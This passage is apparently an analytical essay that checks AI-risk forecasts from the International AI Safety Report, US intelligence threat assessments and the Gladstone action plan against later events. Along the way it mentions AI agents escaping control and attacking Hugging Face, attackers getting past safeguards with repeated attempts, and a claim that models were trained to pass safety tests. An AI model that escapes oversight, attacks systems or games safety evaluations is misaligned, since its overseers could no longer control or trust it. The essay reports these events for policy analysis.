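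| AI cannot carry out attacks entirely by itself | February 2026 | Attack on Hugging Face, July 2026 | 5 |
| Existing AI cannot undermine human control | January 2025 | Escapes and attacks of July 2026 | 18 |
| Coding agents reliable up to half an hour | February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6, probably | Under 1 |
| Current AI lacks the capabilities for loss of control | May 2024 | Not clearly overtaken | 31 so far |

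The fall in lifetimes across the cyber rows, from 16 months to 8 to 5, is weak evidence of acceleration. The same event ended the first two, so the eight-month difference between them is the gap between the two editions. The statements also differ in strength. A claim that AI can do nothing sophisticated will be overturned sooner than a claim that it cannot do everything, and a claim with a number in it will probably be overturned soonest. It would be wrong to mark the experts down for the half-hour figure, since it is the only statement in the table from which readers could learn how fast things were changing.

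All but one of the revisions between editions went towards more capability or more concern. The exception is the consensus on loss of control, which the experts repeated. If the experts had been as likely to overstate as to understate what was coming, we would expect a few downward revisions. But this is a small sample of sentences, chosen because they concern the gravest risks. Capabilities also almost never go backwards, so a description of the present that needs correcting will nearly always need correcting upwards.

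### What the two updates added

The experts had planned to report once a year, but they issued an update on 15 October 2025. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explained in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that the field had moved too quickly for an annual report. In the foreword to *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), Bengio wrote that significant changes could occur within months, "sometimes weeks".

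The October 2025 update shows most clearly how the experts' view of reasoning models changed. In under two years, they went from presenting better reasoning as a research direction to presenting it as one of the main sources of progress. In May 2024 they noted that researchers were trying to improve models' step-by-step reasoning and that progress, "if it occurs", could matter for managing risk. By January 2025 they thought the new approach had "shown promise", and described it as an extra path in case ordinary scaling (training with more computing power and data) brought diminishing returns. In October they credited it with letting AI systems do more kinds of work. By February 2026 they wrote that improvements "increasingly" came from techniques applied after a model's initial training.

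The November update on safeguards reported that developers were combining protections in training, in use and in monitoring afterwards, so that one failure would not be enough to cause harm. It also found that models had become better at resisting prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. However, sophisticated attackers could still get past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts.

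If the attempts were independent, the 50% chance of success over ten attempts would mean about a 7% chance on each, so the safeguards would stop about 93 attempts in 100. An attacker with fifty attempts would still succeed about 97% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, because attackers learn from their failures and some requests may be much harder to get through than others. But the calculation shows how a company can truthfully report that it blocks nearly all attempts and still fail to stop a patient attacker.

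It was also an improvement in the reporting. In May 2024 the experts had written that adversaries could usually defeat safeguards "with low to moderate effort". That description is too vague to measure later safeguards against, whereas a future edition could easily repeat a test with ten attempts. Bengio and the other experts added that open-weight models were less than a year behind the leading closed ones. If so, even the best possible safeguards on a closed model would delay misuse of a given capability by less than a year, unless somebody found a way to protect the open models.

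### Where the experts looked ahead

The International AI Safety Report's main statement about the future, in both of its first two editions, was that capabilities could advance "slowly, rapidly, or extremely rapidly". In January 2025 the experts added that the available evidence and expert opinion supported each possibility. They gave no probabilities, and if they had given each speed a one-in-three chance, their score would have been the same whatever happened. The statement therefore contained no forecast, though it may still have been useful to a minister who had assumed that progress would be slow.

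The experts did use the three speeds to make one conditional forecast. If progress were extremely rapid, they wrote, it would be impossible to rule out AI capable of causing loss of control within the next several years. Otherwise, such capabilities were "unlikely" to appear in that time. The first half cannot be wrong, because it is only a claim that something is possible. The experts also never put a figure on "extremely rapid", so the second half is hard to test. If dangerous capabilities did appear by 2028, anyone could reply that progress must have been extremely rapid after all. A threshold fixed in advance would have prevented this. For example, the experts could have defined progress as extremely rapid if the length of task that models could complete doubled in less than four months, as it does by METR's latest estimate.

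The forecasts about computing power are much more precise. In May 2024 the experts expected that, if trends continued, some models at the end of 2026 would be trained with 40 to 100 times as much computing power as the largest models of 2023. Better methods would use that power 3 to 20 times as efficiently. In January 2025 they raised the estimates to roughly 100 times the power and 27 times the efficiency. Multiplying the two factors implies an effective increase of 120 to 2,000 times in the first forecast and about 2,700 times in the second, which is above the earlier range.

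The deadline is the end of this month, but the test will be weak. Companies often don't disclose how much computing power they use, and the January experts warned that outside estimates for undisclosed models such as GPT-4 could be wrong by a factor of five. A new model that appeared to use 100 times as much as GPT-4 might therefore use anywhere from 20 to 500 times as much, even if the estimate for the new model were perfect. Both forecasts also depend on trends continuing, so a shortfall would reflect a change in those trends rather than a mistake in the experts' calculations.

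### The note on o3

The experts stopped writing on 5 December 2024. Before the report came out in January, OpenAI published early results showing that o3, the successor to o1, did far better than any earlier model on some of the hardest tests of programming, science and abstract reasoning. Bengio added a note at the front of the report, saying that o3 had made a breakthrough on an abstract reasoning test that many experts, "including myself", had until recently thought out of reach.

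Bengio concluded that the pace of progress "may remain high or even accelerate", and that readers should remember AI had gained capabilities since the experts wrote their risk assessments. OpenAI had not released o3, and there was no public information about how well it handled open-ended work, so he could neither confirm nor rule out major new risks.

This was probably the best foresight in the January edition. It contains the word "may", so it gets no score, but a reader who took it seriously would have been better prepared for 2025 than one who read only the report's chapters. Bengio could say it partly because he was writing alone and did not need anyone else to agree. He also admitted that he had been surprised, which helps readers judge how far to trust expert expectations.

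The note was a weak correction because the findings in the chapters after it were not updated. The cyber and biology chapters open with a pointer to the note, but their figures are still those for o1 and earlier models. Bengio named loss of control among the risks to which the o3 results were relevant, yet the key information box at the start of that chapter doesn't mention the note. Officials who turned straight to that box would have read that capabilities had made a "modest advancement", without learning that the chair thought the situation had changed.

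### Was the caution justified?

The case for the experts' caution is that governments had asked them to summarise the science in a text that a panel nominated by 30 countries could accept. Their standards for the sources they would cite included a clear account of methods and limitations. If they had written in May 2024 that AI would soon give experts better plans for biological weapons, they would have been right, but they would have had almost no research to cite. A panel that makes such claims without evidence will sometimes be wrong, and after one false alarm governments may ignore its next warning.

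The recorded dissent also supports this view. Panel members who disagreed with the interim report could have their views printed at the end. Only Ciarán Seoighe of Ireland objected to its tone, calling it "excessively negative" and saying it might leave policymakers thinking the outlook was bleak whatever they did. No panel member recorded an objection that the text was too reassuring. A bolder draft would presumably have drawn more objections like Seoighe's.

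The opposing view is that phrases such as "no strong evidence" are ambiguous. They can mean that researchers looked hard and found nothing, or that hardly anyone has looked. In the biology chapter, the phrase mostly had the second meaning. The two meanings call for very different reactions, but a busy minister reading the summary had little way to tell which one applied.

The phrase should have given little comfort, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a minister thought there was a 50% chance that models already gave dangerous help, and that the few existing studies had a 30% chance of detecting such help if it existed. Assuming the studies never raised false alarms, their failure to find anything should have lowered the minister's estimate only to about 41%. The studies would have needed about an 89% chance of detecting the help to lower the estimate to 10%.

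I don't think this makes the experts' conclusion wrong, but it does count against their wording.

 

It is harder to establish whether ministers took "no strong evidence" as reassurance. Seoighe evidently did not find the interim report reassuring, and the warning about untested future threats was only a sentence or two away. Still, people tend to remember a headline better than its qualification, and a briefing note is more likely to include that phrase than the warning.

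The interim report also lacked some evidence because Bengio chose to take no input from private companies, to avoid conflicts of interest. That was a reasonable precaution, but the companies knew more than anyone else about what their next models could do. The following edition had industry reviewers, including some from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. None were listed from OpenAI, whose o3 model made the text out of date before publication, though an OpenAI reviewer might not have been free to mention o3 anyway.

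The experts could have kept their standards of evidence and still told readers more. Next to "no strong evidence", they could have stated how many studies existed, what those studies could have detected and which tasks nobody had tested. The body of the interim report already contained all or nearly all of this information. Readers also learned that some experts thought loss of control implausible and others thought it likely, but not whether the second group was a twentieth of the field or half of it. The experts could have polled themselves anonymously, which would have required no consensus, and repeated the poll in later editions.

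By 2026 Bengio had reversed the burden of proof. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) quotes him as saying that science "currently cannot guarantee" that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm. In May 2024 the experts had already written that no known method gave strong assurances against harm, but this appeared in the passage on safeguards, several pages after the statement that there was no strong evidence of biological risk.

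## Checking the US intelligence community's annual threat assessments

The US annual threat assessments contain very little about AI that anyone could judge right or wrong. They mostly describe what China and Russia are already doing with the technology, and their few forecasts have no clear threshold. Their omissions are a more serious fault. The 30-page assessment published in March 2025 doesn't mention AI in any of its passages on hacking. Six months later, Chinese spies were using an American AI model to attack about thirty organisations.

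### What the agencies publish

Section 617 of the Intelligence Authorization Act for 2021 requires the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) to produce the threat assessment each year. Tulsi Gabbard, then the ODNI's director, told senators that the assessment was the collective view of 18 intelligence organisations, which drew on secret intelligence, open sources and private companies (Gabbard (2025), in *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community*). Because the assessment mainly covers the coming year, a checker can treat any undated forecast as due within twelve months.

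In each edition, the agencies offer policymakers more information "in a classified setting", so a subject's absence from the public text doesn't prove that the agencies were unaware of it. But many readers have only the public text. The law firm Steptoe, in *US Intelligence’s 2025 Worldwide Threat Assessment* (2025), recommends it to businesses as a guide to what the government considers a threat.

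| Edition | Newest evidence | Made public | Separate heading for AI | Foreword on AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 18 January | 8 March | No | Not named |
| 2024 | 22 January | 11 March | No | Advancing rapidly, with more breakthroughs to come |
| 2025 | 18 March | 25 March | No | Not named |
| 2026 | 14 March | 18 March | Yes | "Significant impact on national security" |

The release dates for 2023 and 2026 come from ODNI and its news release, and the 2024 date comes from Intelligence Community News' *ODNI releases 2024 IC threat assessment* (2024). For 2025, the table gives the date of Gabbard's testimony. The publication lag, the time between a report's newest evidence and its release, fell from seven weeks to one week or less. These lags are too short to explain much of what the agencies missed.

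The assessments' subjects also change with the government's priorities. Steptoe noted that the 2025 edition was narrower than earlier ones and put criminal groups first. Gabbard (2026) told senators that the agencies were following an existing structure of priorities. Kozlowskyj (2026) saw a "structural shift" in the 2026 edition's emphasis on AI and quantum computing. The change looks smaller compared with the 2023 and 2024 editions, which also had separate sections on technology. The exception was 2025, when the agencies discussed technology only under China and Russia.

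### What they said about AI

The agencies finished gathering evidence for ODNI's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2023) seven weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, so it would be unfair to expect much from them on chatbots. The 2024 and 2025 editions are the best tests, since the year covered by the 2026 edition is not over. The table lists the main statements in those two editions about hostile or military uses of AI, and two broader ones.

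| Edition | Actor | Statement | Type | Probability word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Nobody named | Advances in AI and other fields bring further breakthroughs | Forecast | Probably |
| 2024 | Nobody named | AI leads to new computer viruses or chemical weapons | Possibility | None |
| 2024 | China | Researches AI for missile guidance, finding targets and autonomous systems | Present | None |
| 2024 | China | Improves its use of AI in intelligence operations | Present | None |
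| 2024 | China | Experiments with generative AI in influence operations | Present | None |
| 2024 | Russia | Uses generative AI to reach Western audiences | Possibility | "May" |
| 2024 | Russia | Develops deepfakes that can fool experts | Present | None |
| 2024 | Governments | Use generative AI to repress critics abroad | Forecast | Likely |
| 2025 | China | Has a strategy to become the most influential AI power by 2030 | Present | Almost certainly |
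| 2025 | Chinese military | Plans to use language models for fake news, false personas and "attack networks" | Present | Probably |
| 2025 | China | Uses influence operations more regularly, helped by AI | Forecast | Likely |
| 2025 | Russia | Improves its tactics for future conflicts by using AI | Forecast | Probably |
| 2025 | Russia | Uses AI for deepfakes and against drones | Present | None |

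AI appears on seven of the 40 pages in the 2024 edition and on four of the 30 in the 2025 edition. In both years the agencies discussed generative AI without naming a model or an AI company. Neither edition covers loss of control. The 2024 edition's only sentence on misuse by small groups is the one about computer viruses and chemical weapons, which does not say who might make them. The 2025 edition omits that sentence.

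Only four of the thirteen statements are forecasts with a probability word, and none of the four is a good test. "Likely" and "probably" both mean 55% to 80% on the American scale. The forecast of further breakthroughs came true, but it was almost certain to. The forecast about repression covers "the next several years" and is hard to check, because a government that spies on exiles will not publish its methods. The agencies wrote that Beijing was "likely to feel emboldened" to use influence operations more regularly, which is partly a claim about what Chinese leaders feel. They predicted better Russian tactics "in the event of future conflicts" with the United States or its NATO allies, but there has been no such conflict.

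The same agencies made a precise forecast about computer chips. In 2024 they projected that by 2025 China would produce 40% of the world's 28-nanometre chips, an older type used in cars and appliances. A year later they put China's share of world capacity for chips of that size and larger at 39.3%. The two measures differ slightly, but the projection was close. The agencies had based it on the number of new factories due to open. They could have made a similar forecast about AI, such as how many months the best Chinese model would trail the best American one in a year's time.

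### China's aim for 2030

The strongest wording in the 2025 edition is that China "almost certainly" has a national strategy to displace the United States as the world's most influential AI power by 2030. The agencies were 95% to 99% sure that the strategy existed, but they gave no probability that it would succeed. This was a fairly safe claim about 2025, since China had adopted a national AI development plan in 2017. The agencies mentioned the 2030 aim again in 2026 and called China "the most capable competitor in this field", according to The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won’t Be Won by the Best Model*.

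Specialists disagree about what China is trying to achieve with AI. Chan (2026), of the Brookings Institution, told a House committee that Chinese policymakers want to use AI throughout the economy and are not aiming for artificial general intelligence (AGI). Johnson (2025) argues that AGI is now part of Chinese state planning, with milestones in 2027, 2030 and 2035. Johnson also thinks Beijing sees frontier breakthroughs and wide adoption as reinforcing each other, so the disagreement is mainly about frontier breakthroughs. ODNI's phrase "most influential" could fit either view, so the statement is hard to contradict and will be hard to check in 2030.

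By some measures, China has already come close to the US in AI. Futurism quotes a Stanford report, which found that DeepSeek-R1 briefly matched the best American model in February 2025 and that the American lead was 2.7% in March 2026. *China has ‘nearly erased’ America’s lead in AI* (Rogelberg, 2026) takes the phrase "nearly erased" from the same report. But AEI's *AI Competition with China Continues to Heat Up* reports that a witness at a congressional hearing said China's frontier AI was generally thought to be about seven months behind.

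Both figures can be right, because a small difference in test scores may represent several months of work. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every 3.6 months, as METR estimates, a country seven months behind on the same path would have models that can complete tasks only about a quarter as long. American private investment in AI was about 21 times China's in 2025, at $258.9 billion against $12.4 billion. Anyone who wants to judge the strategy in 2030 should decide now whether influence means having the best models, the most users or something else.

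The February 2025 result also shows that the 2025 edition left out how good China's best model was. DeepSeek-R1 had roughly caught up with the best American models a month before the agencies stopped gathering evidence, but they wrote only that China was having "a boom in generative AI" and had produced many models. They also repeated, almost word for word, their 2024 statement that Chinese firms lead the world in voice and image recognition, video analytics and mass surveillance. That may have been true, but by then it was no longer the most important fact about Chinese AI.

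### Influence operations

The agencies were most accurate about propaganda. In early 2024 they wrote that China was experimenting with generative AI and that Russia might use it to reach Western audiences. A year later they reported that pro-China accounts had used AI-generated newsreaders and profile pictures in 2024 to stir up arguments over drug use, immigration and abortion. They also reported that Russia was making "highly-capable deepfakes" to spread misinformation.

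This is a modest success. The Chinese experiments had already begun when the agencies described them, and the agencies wrote only "may" about Russia, so that claim could not have proved wrong. The evidence also comes from the agencies themselves, so they were in effect judging their own assessments. They gave examples of what the accounts had posted, but no examples of people the posts had persuaded.

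The 2026 assessment dropped influence operations from its account of AI, according to Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026). The assessment instead discussed economic competition and combat, where AI had already influenced the choice of targets. The previous two editions had discussed influence operations more than any other hostile use of AI, and nothing suggests that Russia or China has given them up. November's midterm elections could show whether the omission mattered, if investigators publish their findings before the edition's year ends in March 2027.

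### A test for omissions

A short report has to leave out most subjects, so a critic with hindsight can always find something missing. A fair check could count an omission against the agencies only if the subject was a possible threat to the United States, someone had publicly warned about it before the agencies stopped gathering evidence, and it mattered within a year of publication, for example by contributing to a known attack or leading a major company to add serious protections. Requiring an earlier warning avoids blaming the agencies for missing threats that nobody had publicly identified.

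| Capability | Edition | Within a year | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI helps hackers | 2024 | Criminals and spies made more use of it | Mentioned, in half a sentence |
| AI helps hackers | 2025 | AI-assisted extortion and espionage | Omitted |
| AI helps develop biological weapons | 2024 | OpenAI raised its own risk rating | Omitted, but borderline |
| AI helps develop biological weapons | 2025 | Anthropic added stronger protections | Omitted |
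| AI escapes its developer's control | 2025 | No serious case until July 2026 | Does not count |

The clearest omission is AI's role in hacking, which the 2025 assessment left out. The agencies described criminals attacking poorly protected hospitals and local governments, and Chinese hackers getting into American telephone networks, but did not connect either to AI. That same year, Anthropic caught an extortionist and Chinese spies using its coding tool.

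The best evidence in the agencies' favour is their statement that the Chinese military probably planned to use language models to "enable attack networks". This might refer to hacking, but the rest of the sentence is about deception, fake news and false personas, so "attack networks" more likely means groups of fake accounts. Even if it does mean hacking, the statement covers only the Chinese military and not criminals.

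The threat was probably foreseeable, since the agencies had themselves mentioned AI-generated computer viruses in 2024. The Department of Homeland Security had been more specific. Its September 2023 Homeland Threat Assessment, an annual report on threats inside the United States, warned that hackers had begun testing malware developed with AI, and that such tools could make attacks larger, faster and harder to detect. The British NCSC published an assessment devoted to the subject in January 2024 and another six weeks after Gabbard's testimony.

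The agencies seem to have reused old text in their passages on biological weapons. In 2023 they wrote that advances in "bioinformatics, synthetic biology, nanotechnology, and genomic editing" could enable new biological weapons, as quoted in WTTL's *Intelligence Threat Assessment Released* (2023). In 2024 they repeated the list but changed "weapons" to "threats". They did not add AI, although three months earlier the British government had linked it to biological weapons and President Biden had ordered a report on the danger. In 2025 they removed the sentence. This omission has probably done less harm than the one on hacking, since no publicly known biological attack has depended on AI.

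When an assessment omits a threat, the agencies may have thought it real but less urgent than others, or kept it for the classified version, so a checker shouldn't score the omission as a forecast with a probability of zero. The checker should still list omissions beside the Brier score, because otherwise the agencies could improve their record by leaving out every difficult subject.

### Whether the agencies' purpose excuses them

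A defender of the assessments could argue that nobody should blame ODNI for failing to predict what OpenAI or Anthropic would release next. Intelligence agencies study what foreign governments, terrorists and criminals intend to do. They don't test AI models, and the leading ones come from American companies.

The argument explains why the assessments lack benchmarks and probably why they don't discuss loss of control, but it explains little else. In 2024 the agencies wrote about droughts, bird flu and El Niño, which have no intentions. They also routinely describe adversaries' capabilities, including the range of individual Chinese missiles. A hacker's capabilities now depend partly on which AI models are for sale. The Chinese spies used a commercial product, so someone who knew their intentions but nothing about the product would have underestimated what they could do.

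The defence is stronger for the 2025 assessment than for the 2024 one, because by then the agencies had dropped climate, disease and most other subjects without a human adversary. But they kept a passage on cyber criminals and separate ones on the hacking capabilities of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and they could have mentioned AI briefly in any of these.

The 2026 edition will be a harder test. The National Interest (2026) praised its analysis of cyber threats but complained that the agencies had hedged on specific operations already under way. A few weeks after the edition came out, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a full attack on one of the institute's test networks. By May, JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) was citing the model's ability to find software flaws to show what was at stake between the United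 States and China. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, another American company. No foreign government had planned that attack, so it does not fit naturally in a report on adversaries' intentions.

ODNI could remove much of the uncertainty by adding a short list of threats the agencies had considered and judged less urgent, with a probability for each. If the agencies had written in March 2025 that hackers were unlikely to gain much from AI in the coming year, they would have been wrong. But readers would have known the agencies' view and could have compared it with what the NCSC published six weeks later.

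## Checking the 2024 Gladstone action plan

The Gladstone action plan and its companion survey contain bolder claims about AI than the official assessments of the same period. Their main dated forecast about dangerous capabilities probably came true. Gladstone was less reliable about what models could already do in 2023, and its suggested limit on computing power would have become much less effective within three years. The best-known number linked to the plan, a 4% to 20% chance of an AI disaster in 2024, is almost impossible to judge from what happened.

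### The plan and the survey

According to TIME's *U.S. Must Move ‘Decisively’ to Avert ‘Extinction-Level’ Threat From AI*, the State Department paid $250,000 for the 247-page plan. The department's weapons proliferation bureau wanted help deciding whether to add AI to the risks it monitors. Gladstone AI had four people at the time. Brothers Edouard and Jeremie Harris, who had briefed officials on AI since 2021, wrote the plan with Mark Beall, who had worked at the Defense Department.

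In *Defense in Depth*, Harris, Harris and Beall (2024) drew on thirteen months of interviews in the American, British and Canadian governments, cloud computing companies, AI safety organisations and the leading AI companies. They concentrated on two dangers: weaponisation, in which people use AI for biological, chemical or cyber attacks, and loss of control, in which an AI system becomes so capable that it "escapes all human efforts to contain its impact". They thought competition made both worse, because companies gain more from building powerful systems quickly than from securing them. Their remedies included a licensing agency, criminal liability and an international treaty.

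Most of the forecasts with dates are in *Survey of AI Technologies and AI R&D Trajectories* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2023), which gives the technical background the plan relies on. The company submitted the survey on 3 November 2023, the day after the Bletchley summit ended. As with the plan, the State Department funded the survey without endorsing its contents.

### What has come due

| Statement | Wording | Due | Record to December 2026 |
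|---|---|---|---|
| AI supports autonomous hacking agents and lets untrained people re-engineer biochemical compounds | "Already" | Describes 2023 | Overstated |
| AI shows at least some of three dangerous capabilities | "Very likely" | November 2026 | Probably true |
| Computing power used to train leading models grows fourfold a year | Past trend | No date | Hard to confirm |
| Open models overtake the best closed ones | "Unlikely" | No date | Has not happened |
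| Spies or criminals succeed in stealing leading models | "Likely" | No date | Success might stay secret |
| AI brings risks on the scale of weapons of mass destruction | "Plausibly" | November 2027 | Not due, and too vague to score |
| AI matches people at all economically useful work | "Plausible", according to company staff | November 2028 | Not due |
| Companies achieve human-level AI or better | Companies' "intent or expectation" | End of the decade | Not due |

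The best test of the action plan is its forecast of three dangerous capabilities. Harris and colleagues reported researchers' concerns that AI developed within 12 to 36 months might be able to carry out catastrophic malware attacks, help design biological weapons and direct swarms of humanlike autonomous agents. They judged it "very likely" that AI would show at least some of these capabilities within three years.

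The evidence is strongest for biological weapons. By mid-2025, models greatly helped novices with written biology tasks, and in 2026 Anthropic treated one of its models as able to help with known biological weapons. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into a real company, but nobody has shown that a model can carry out a catastrophic attack. The last capability is a matter of opinion because "swarms" and "humanlike" have no definitions. Biology alone seems enough to make the forecast true, unless "at least some" means two or more.

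Gladstone did not adopt an official probability scale. On the American one, "very likely" has a midpoint of 87.5%, which would give a squared error of about 0.016. That is a very good result, but the forecast was easier than it sounds because only one of the three capabilities had to appear. If they were independent and each had a 50% chance, the chance of at least one appearing would also be 87.5%. The forecast is therefore not evidence that the company was confident about any particular capability. A separate probability for each would have been much more useful to the State Department.

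The company's description of 2023 was less accurate. AI agents were still failing at most tasks, as the British government had noted a week earlier, and the first trials of chatbots for planning a biological attack found no significant benefit. Harris and colleagues wrote only that AI could "support" these activities, a weak claim, but they presented it beside mass phishing and voice cloning as if all were equally well established. The British government described AI at the time more accurately, but Gladstone better anticipated the following three years.

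The plan's forecasts of human-level AI mostly report other people's views. Harris and colleagues wrote that the leading companies had declared "an intent or expectation" of building it by the end of the decade or earlier, but a company can intend to meet a date without expecting to. The British discussion paper at least reported other researchers' doubts alongside the companies' hopes.

Anyone who plans to check these forecasts should choose a definition of human-level AI now. The plan defines it as AI that outperforms people in all economically and strategically relevant domains. Under the definition in the survey's summary, AI only has to match people at economically useful tasks, and the phrase "all, or nearly all" in the body of the survey allows for a few exceptions. These differences could easily change the date AI reaches human level by years, since AI may still be poor at some jobs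 long after it outperforms people at most.

The statement about computing power describes a trend, but the company used it to argue that progress would continue. At fourfold growth a year, the computing power behind the leading models would increase 64-fold in three years. The *International AI Safety Report* projected a hundredfold increase over roughly the same period, and outside estimates are too rough to show which figure was closer.

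Matching an old model is getting cheaper, even as building the best one gets more expensive. According to the survey, GPT-3 cost about $5 million to train in 2020, and GPT-4 cost between $40 million and several hundred million dollars. By 2023, a company could expect to train a model as good as GPT-3 for a tenth of the original cost. CNAS, a Washington think tank, thought rising costs might leave the most advanced research to an oligopoly. Others could still catch up later, and open-weight models have stayed within about eight months of the leading ones.

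### What one quiet year shows

The estimate for 2024 came from an informal poll of company researchers. According to press accounts, they put the chance of an AI incident with global and irreversible effects during the year at 4% to 20%. *On the Gladstone Report* (Zvi, 2024) reproduces a thread in which Edouard Harris described the question differently. He said that in December 2023 Gladstone asked "a handful" of researchers for the chance that we would "end up on a path to a catastrophic AI outcome" during 2024.

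No publicly known AI incident had global and irreversible effects in 2024, so the event in the press accounts did not happen. The version about a path to catastrophe cannot be scored today, because the world could have started on such a path in 2024 without anyone noticing, and nobody could rule that out until much later.

The table covers the case in which the question was about an incident. It compares both ends of the range with an imaginary sceptic's estimate of 0.1%. The last two columns are for a reader who at first thought the sceptic and the worried researcher equally likely to be right, with a risk that stays the same every year.

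| Estimate for 2024 | Chance of a quiet year | Squared error | Credence in the researcher after one quiet year | Quiet years until credence falls below 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (sceptic) | 99.9% | 0.000001 | – | – |
| 4% | 96% | 0.0016 | 49% | 74 |
| 20% | 80% | 0.04 | 44% | 14 |

The credence comes from Bayes' rule, which gives 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.999), or about 44%, for the 20% estimate. The quiet year is only weak evidence against the worried researchers, so a reader who found them credible in January 2024 should have found them almost as credible a year later. The sceptic has by far the lowest squared error, but would have had it whether or not 0.1% was a sensible estimate.

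Two more years without such an incident would add more evidence, though still not much. If the risk were 20% a year, the chance of no such incident from the start of 2024 to the end of 2026 would be about 51%. Three years without one would lower the reader's credence in the 20% view to about 34%. Somebody who put the risk at 20% in 2024 probably expected it to rise as models improved, which would make those years somewhat stronger evidence against their view.

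Several researchers answered the poll, but all their answers concern the same event, so 2024 provides only one test. We can also infer very little about the group from the range. If five people answered, four could have said 4%. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and journals, so we can see what a typical researcher thinks.

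TIME's *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought, Report Says* reports that Edouard Harris compared the companies' approach to Russian roulette, in which they pull the trigger, find that they are fine and pull it again. With one bullet in six chambers, the chance of dying is about 17%, which is within the researchers' range, and surviving once doesn't prove that the game is safe. But the comparison assumes that AI poses this kind of danger, just as a player knows that the gun is loaded, and people disagree about whether it does. Each year without a disaster should make us slightly more doubtful that the danger exists.

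The percentages may not be ordinary probabilities either. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) says that inside an AI company, a 10% chance of doom can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. Scoring such a number as if it came from someone with a record of similar forecasts would treat it as more precise than its author intended.

A later estimate makes 20% for a single year look high. According to Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026), 272 experts gave a one-in-five chance that within five years AI would gain dangerous weapons capabilities or cause mass harm that could kill millions. Spread evenly, that is about 4.4% a year, close to the bottom of Gladstone's range. The comparison is rough because the two estimates cover different events, and the experts, a larger group answering two and a half years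 later, had seen much stronger models.

A better poll would have asked about smaller events that should become common before a catastrophe, such as an AI system breaking into a real company or a developer losing track of one of its agents. It would also have asked for several dates, so that someone could check the forecasts every few years. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, for example, experts estimated when a major AI-driven harm would occur if one did. They gave a one-in-four chance that it would come by 2031 and an even chance that it would come by 2035.

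### How the limits on computing power aged

Harris and colleagues wanted the government to limit how quickly anyone could train a dangerous model from scratch. As an example, they described rules under which matching GPT-4 would take 18 months on worst-case assumptions. TIME reported that the plan also called for a new agency to set a legal ceiling on the computing power used in training. Gladstone suggested, as an example, a ceiling just above the level used to train GPT-4 and Google's Gemini. The agency could raise it as evidence of safety improved, or lower it if existing models proved dangerous.

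A fixed limit on computing power becomes less effective as training methods improve. The *International AI Safety Report* projected a 27-fold gain in efficiency over the three years to the end of 2026, or about threefold a year. If that projection was right, a developer could now match GPT-4 with a twenty-seventh of the original computing power. On the same hardware, 18 months of training would fall to about 20 days, unless the company's worst-case assumptions already allowed for this. To keep the same model out of reach, regulators would have had to cut the limit by two-thirds every year.

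The ceiling could still have slowed the leading companies. Under a ceiling near GPT-4's level, developers would have had only the 27-fold gain from better methods, without the projected hundredfold growth in computing power. Without the ceiling, at the projected rate of growth, they would have passed a 27-fold total gain after about 15 months, in early 2025. By this crude measure, a ceiling that everyone obeyed would have set the best models of late 2026 back by nearly two years.

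The calculation leaves out abilities that a model gains after its initial training. Reasoning models improved through further training and more time on each problem. A cap on the computing power used for training does not limit how much a model uses to answer a question. Developers can also add abilities cheaply. One example in the survey is Alpaca, a model that approached an early version of ChatGPT on several tasks after $600 of extra training.

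Gladstone had foreseen much of this. In a passage that TIME quoted, it warned that better algorithms might eventually make it "impractical" to control the spread of AI through computing power. It suggested that the agency could explore blocking the publication of research on efficiency, but acknowledged that this might harm American companies and not be feasible.

Critics treated the example numbers as firm proposals. Edouard Harris replied that the plan repeatedly calls them illustrations. That is a fair answer, and the plan also says that regulators should set and update their own thresholds, but readers of a plan for the government will notice the numbers more than the disclaimers. LawAI, a legal research institute, has pointed out that any threshold is somewhat arbitrary, like a speed limit of 65 miles per hour instead of 66, and that limits on AI will probably need regular revision.

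### Critics and replies

Critics most often objected to the plan's tone. Gladstone warned that AI could, in the worst case, pose an "extinction-level threat to the human species". In TheStreet's *Expert on government-commissioned AI threat report* (2024), David Bader, a data scientist at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, said there was "a lot of hype" but also "a lot of real-world threats". That was a reasonable assessment of capabilities. The worst case has not happened, but later models did acquire several of the abilities that had made the warning sound exaggerated.

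The anonymous sources were a more serious problem, because readers could not tell which companies they were describing or whether the other people Gladstone interviewed would have agreed with them. TIME reported that one unnamed employee described a company's approach to safety as lax, while another thought their employer could not contain a human-level AI. The plan also cited someone who believed a company was training its models to pass safety tests. Zvi, who shared most of Gladstone's concerns, thought it had not presented its findings in a way that should convince an informed sceptic.

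Jeremie Harris said many of the employees feared they would lose influence over later decisions if they spoke publicly. Events since then make it hard to argue that Gladstone invented or greatly exaggerated their concern. Three months after the plan came out, current and former OpenAI staff issued a public warning, with estimates of the chance of catastrophic harm as high as 70%, according to the OECD's *OpenAI Employees Warn of Existential AI Risk and Demand Safety Oversight* (2024). Fortune (2026) reported that more than 1,300 employees of leading companies signed a letter in July 2026 calling for tools to slow automated AI development. Both statements confirm that many insiders were worried, but not that their probability estimates were accurate.

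Others objected to the remedies. Greg Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told TIME that the government was "extremely unlikely" to adopt the ceiling unless an outside shock changed its approach. He was sympathetic to the concern about open models but asked whether banning the release of the most powerful ones would simply send developers to Europe. Edouard Harris answered that open source was "overall massively positive" and that Gladstone had spent a long time looking for alternatives. It kept the proposal because users can cheaply remove a model's safeguards and nobody can take back a published model.

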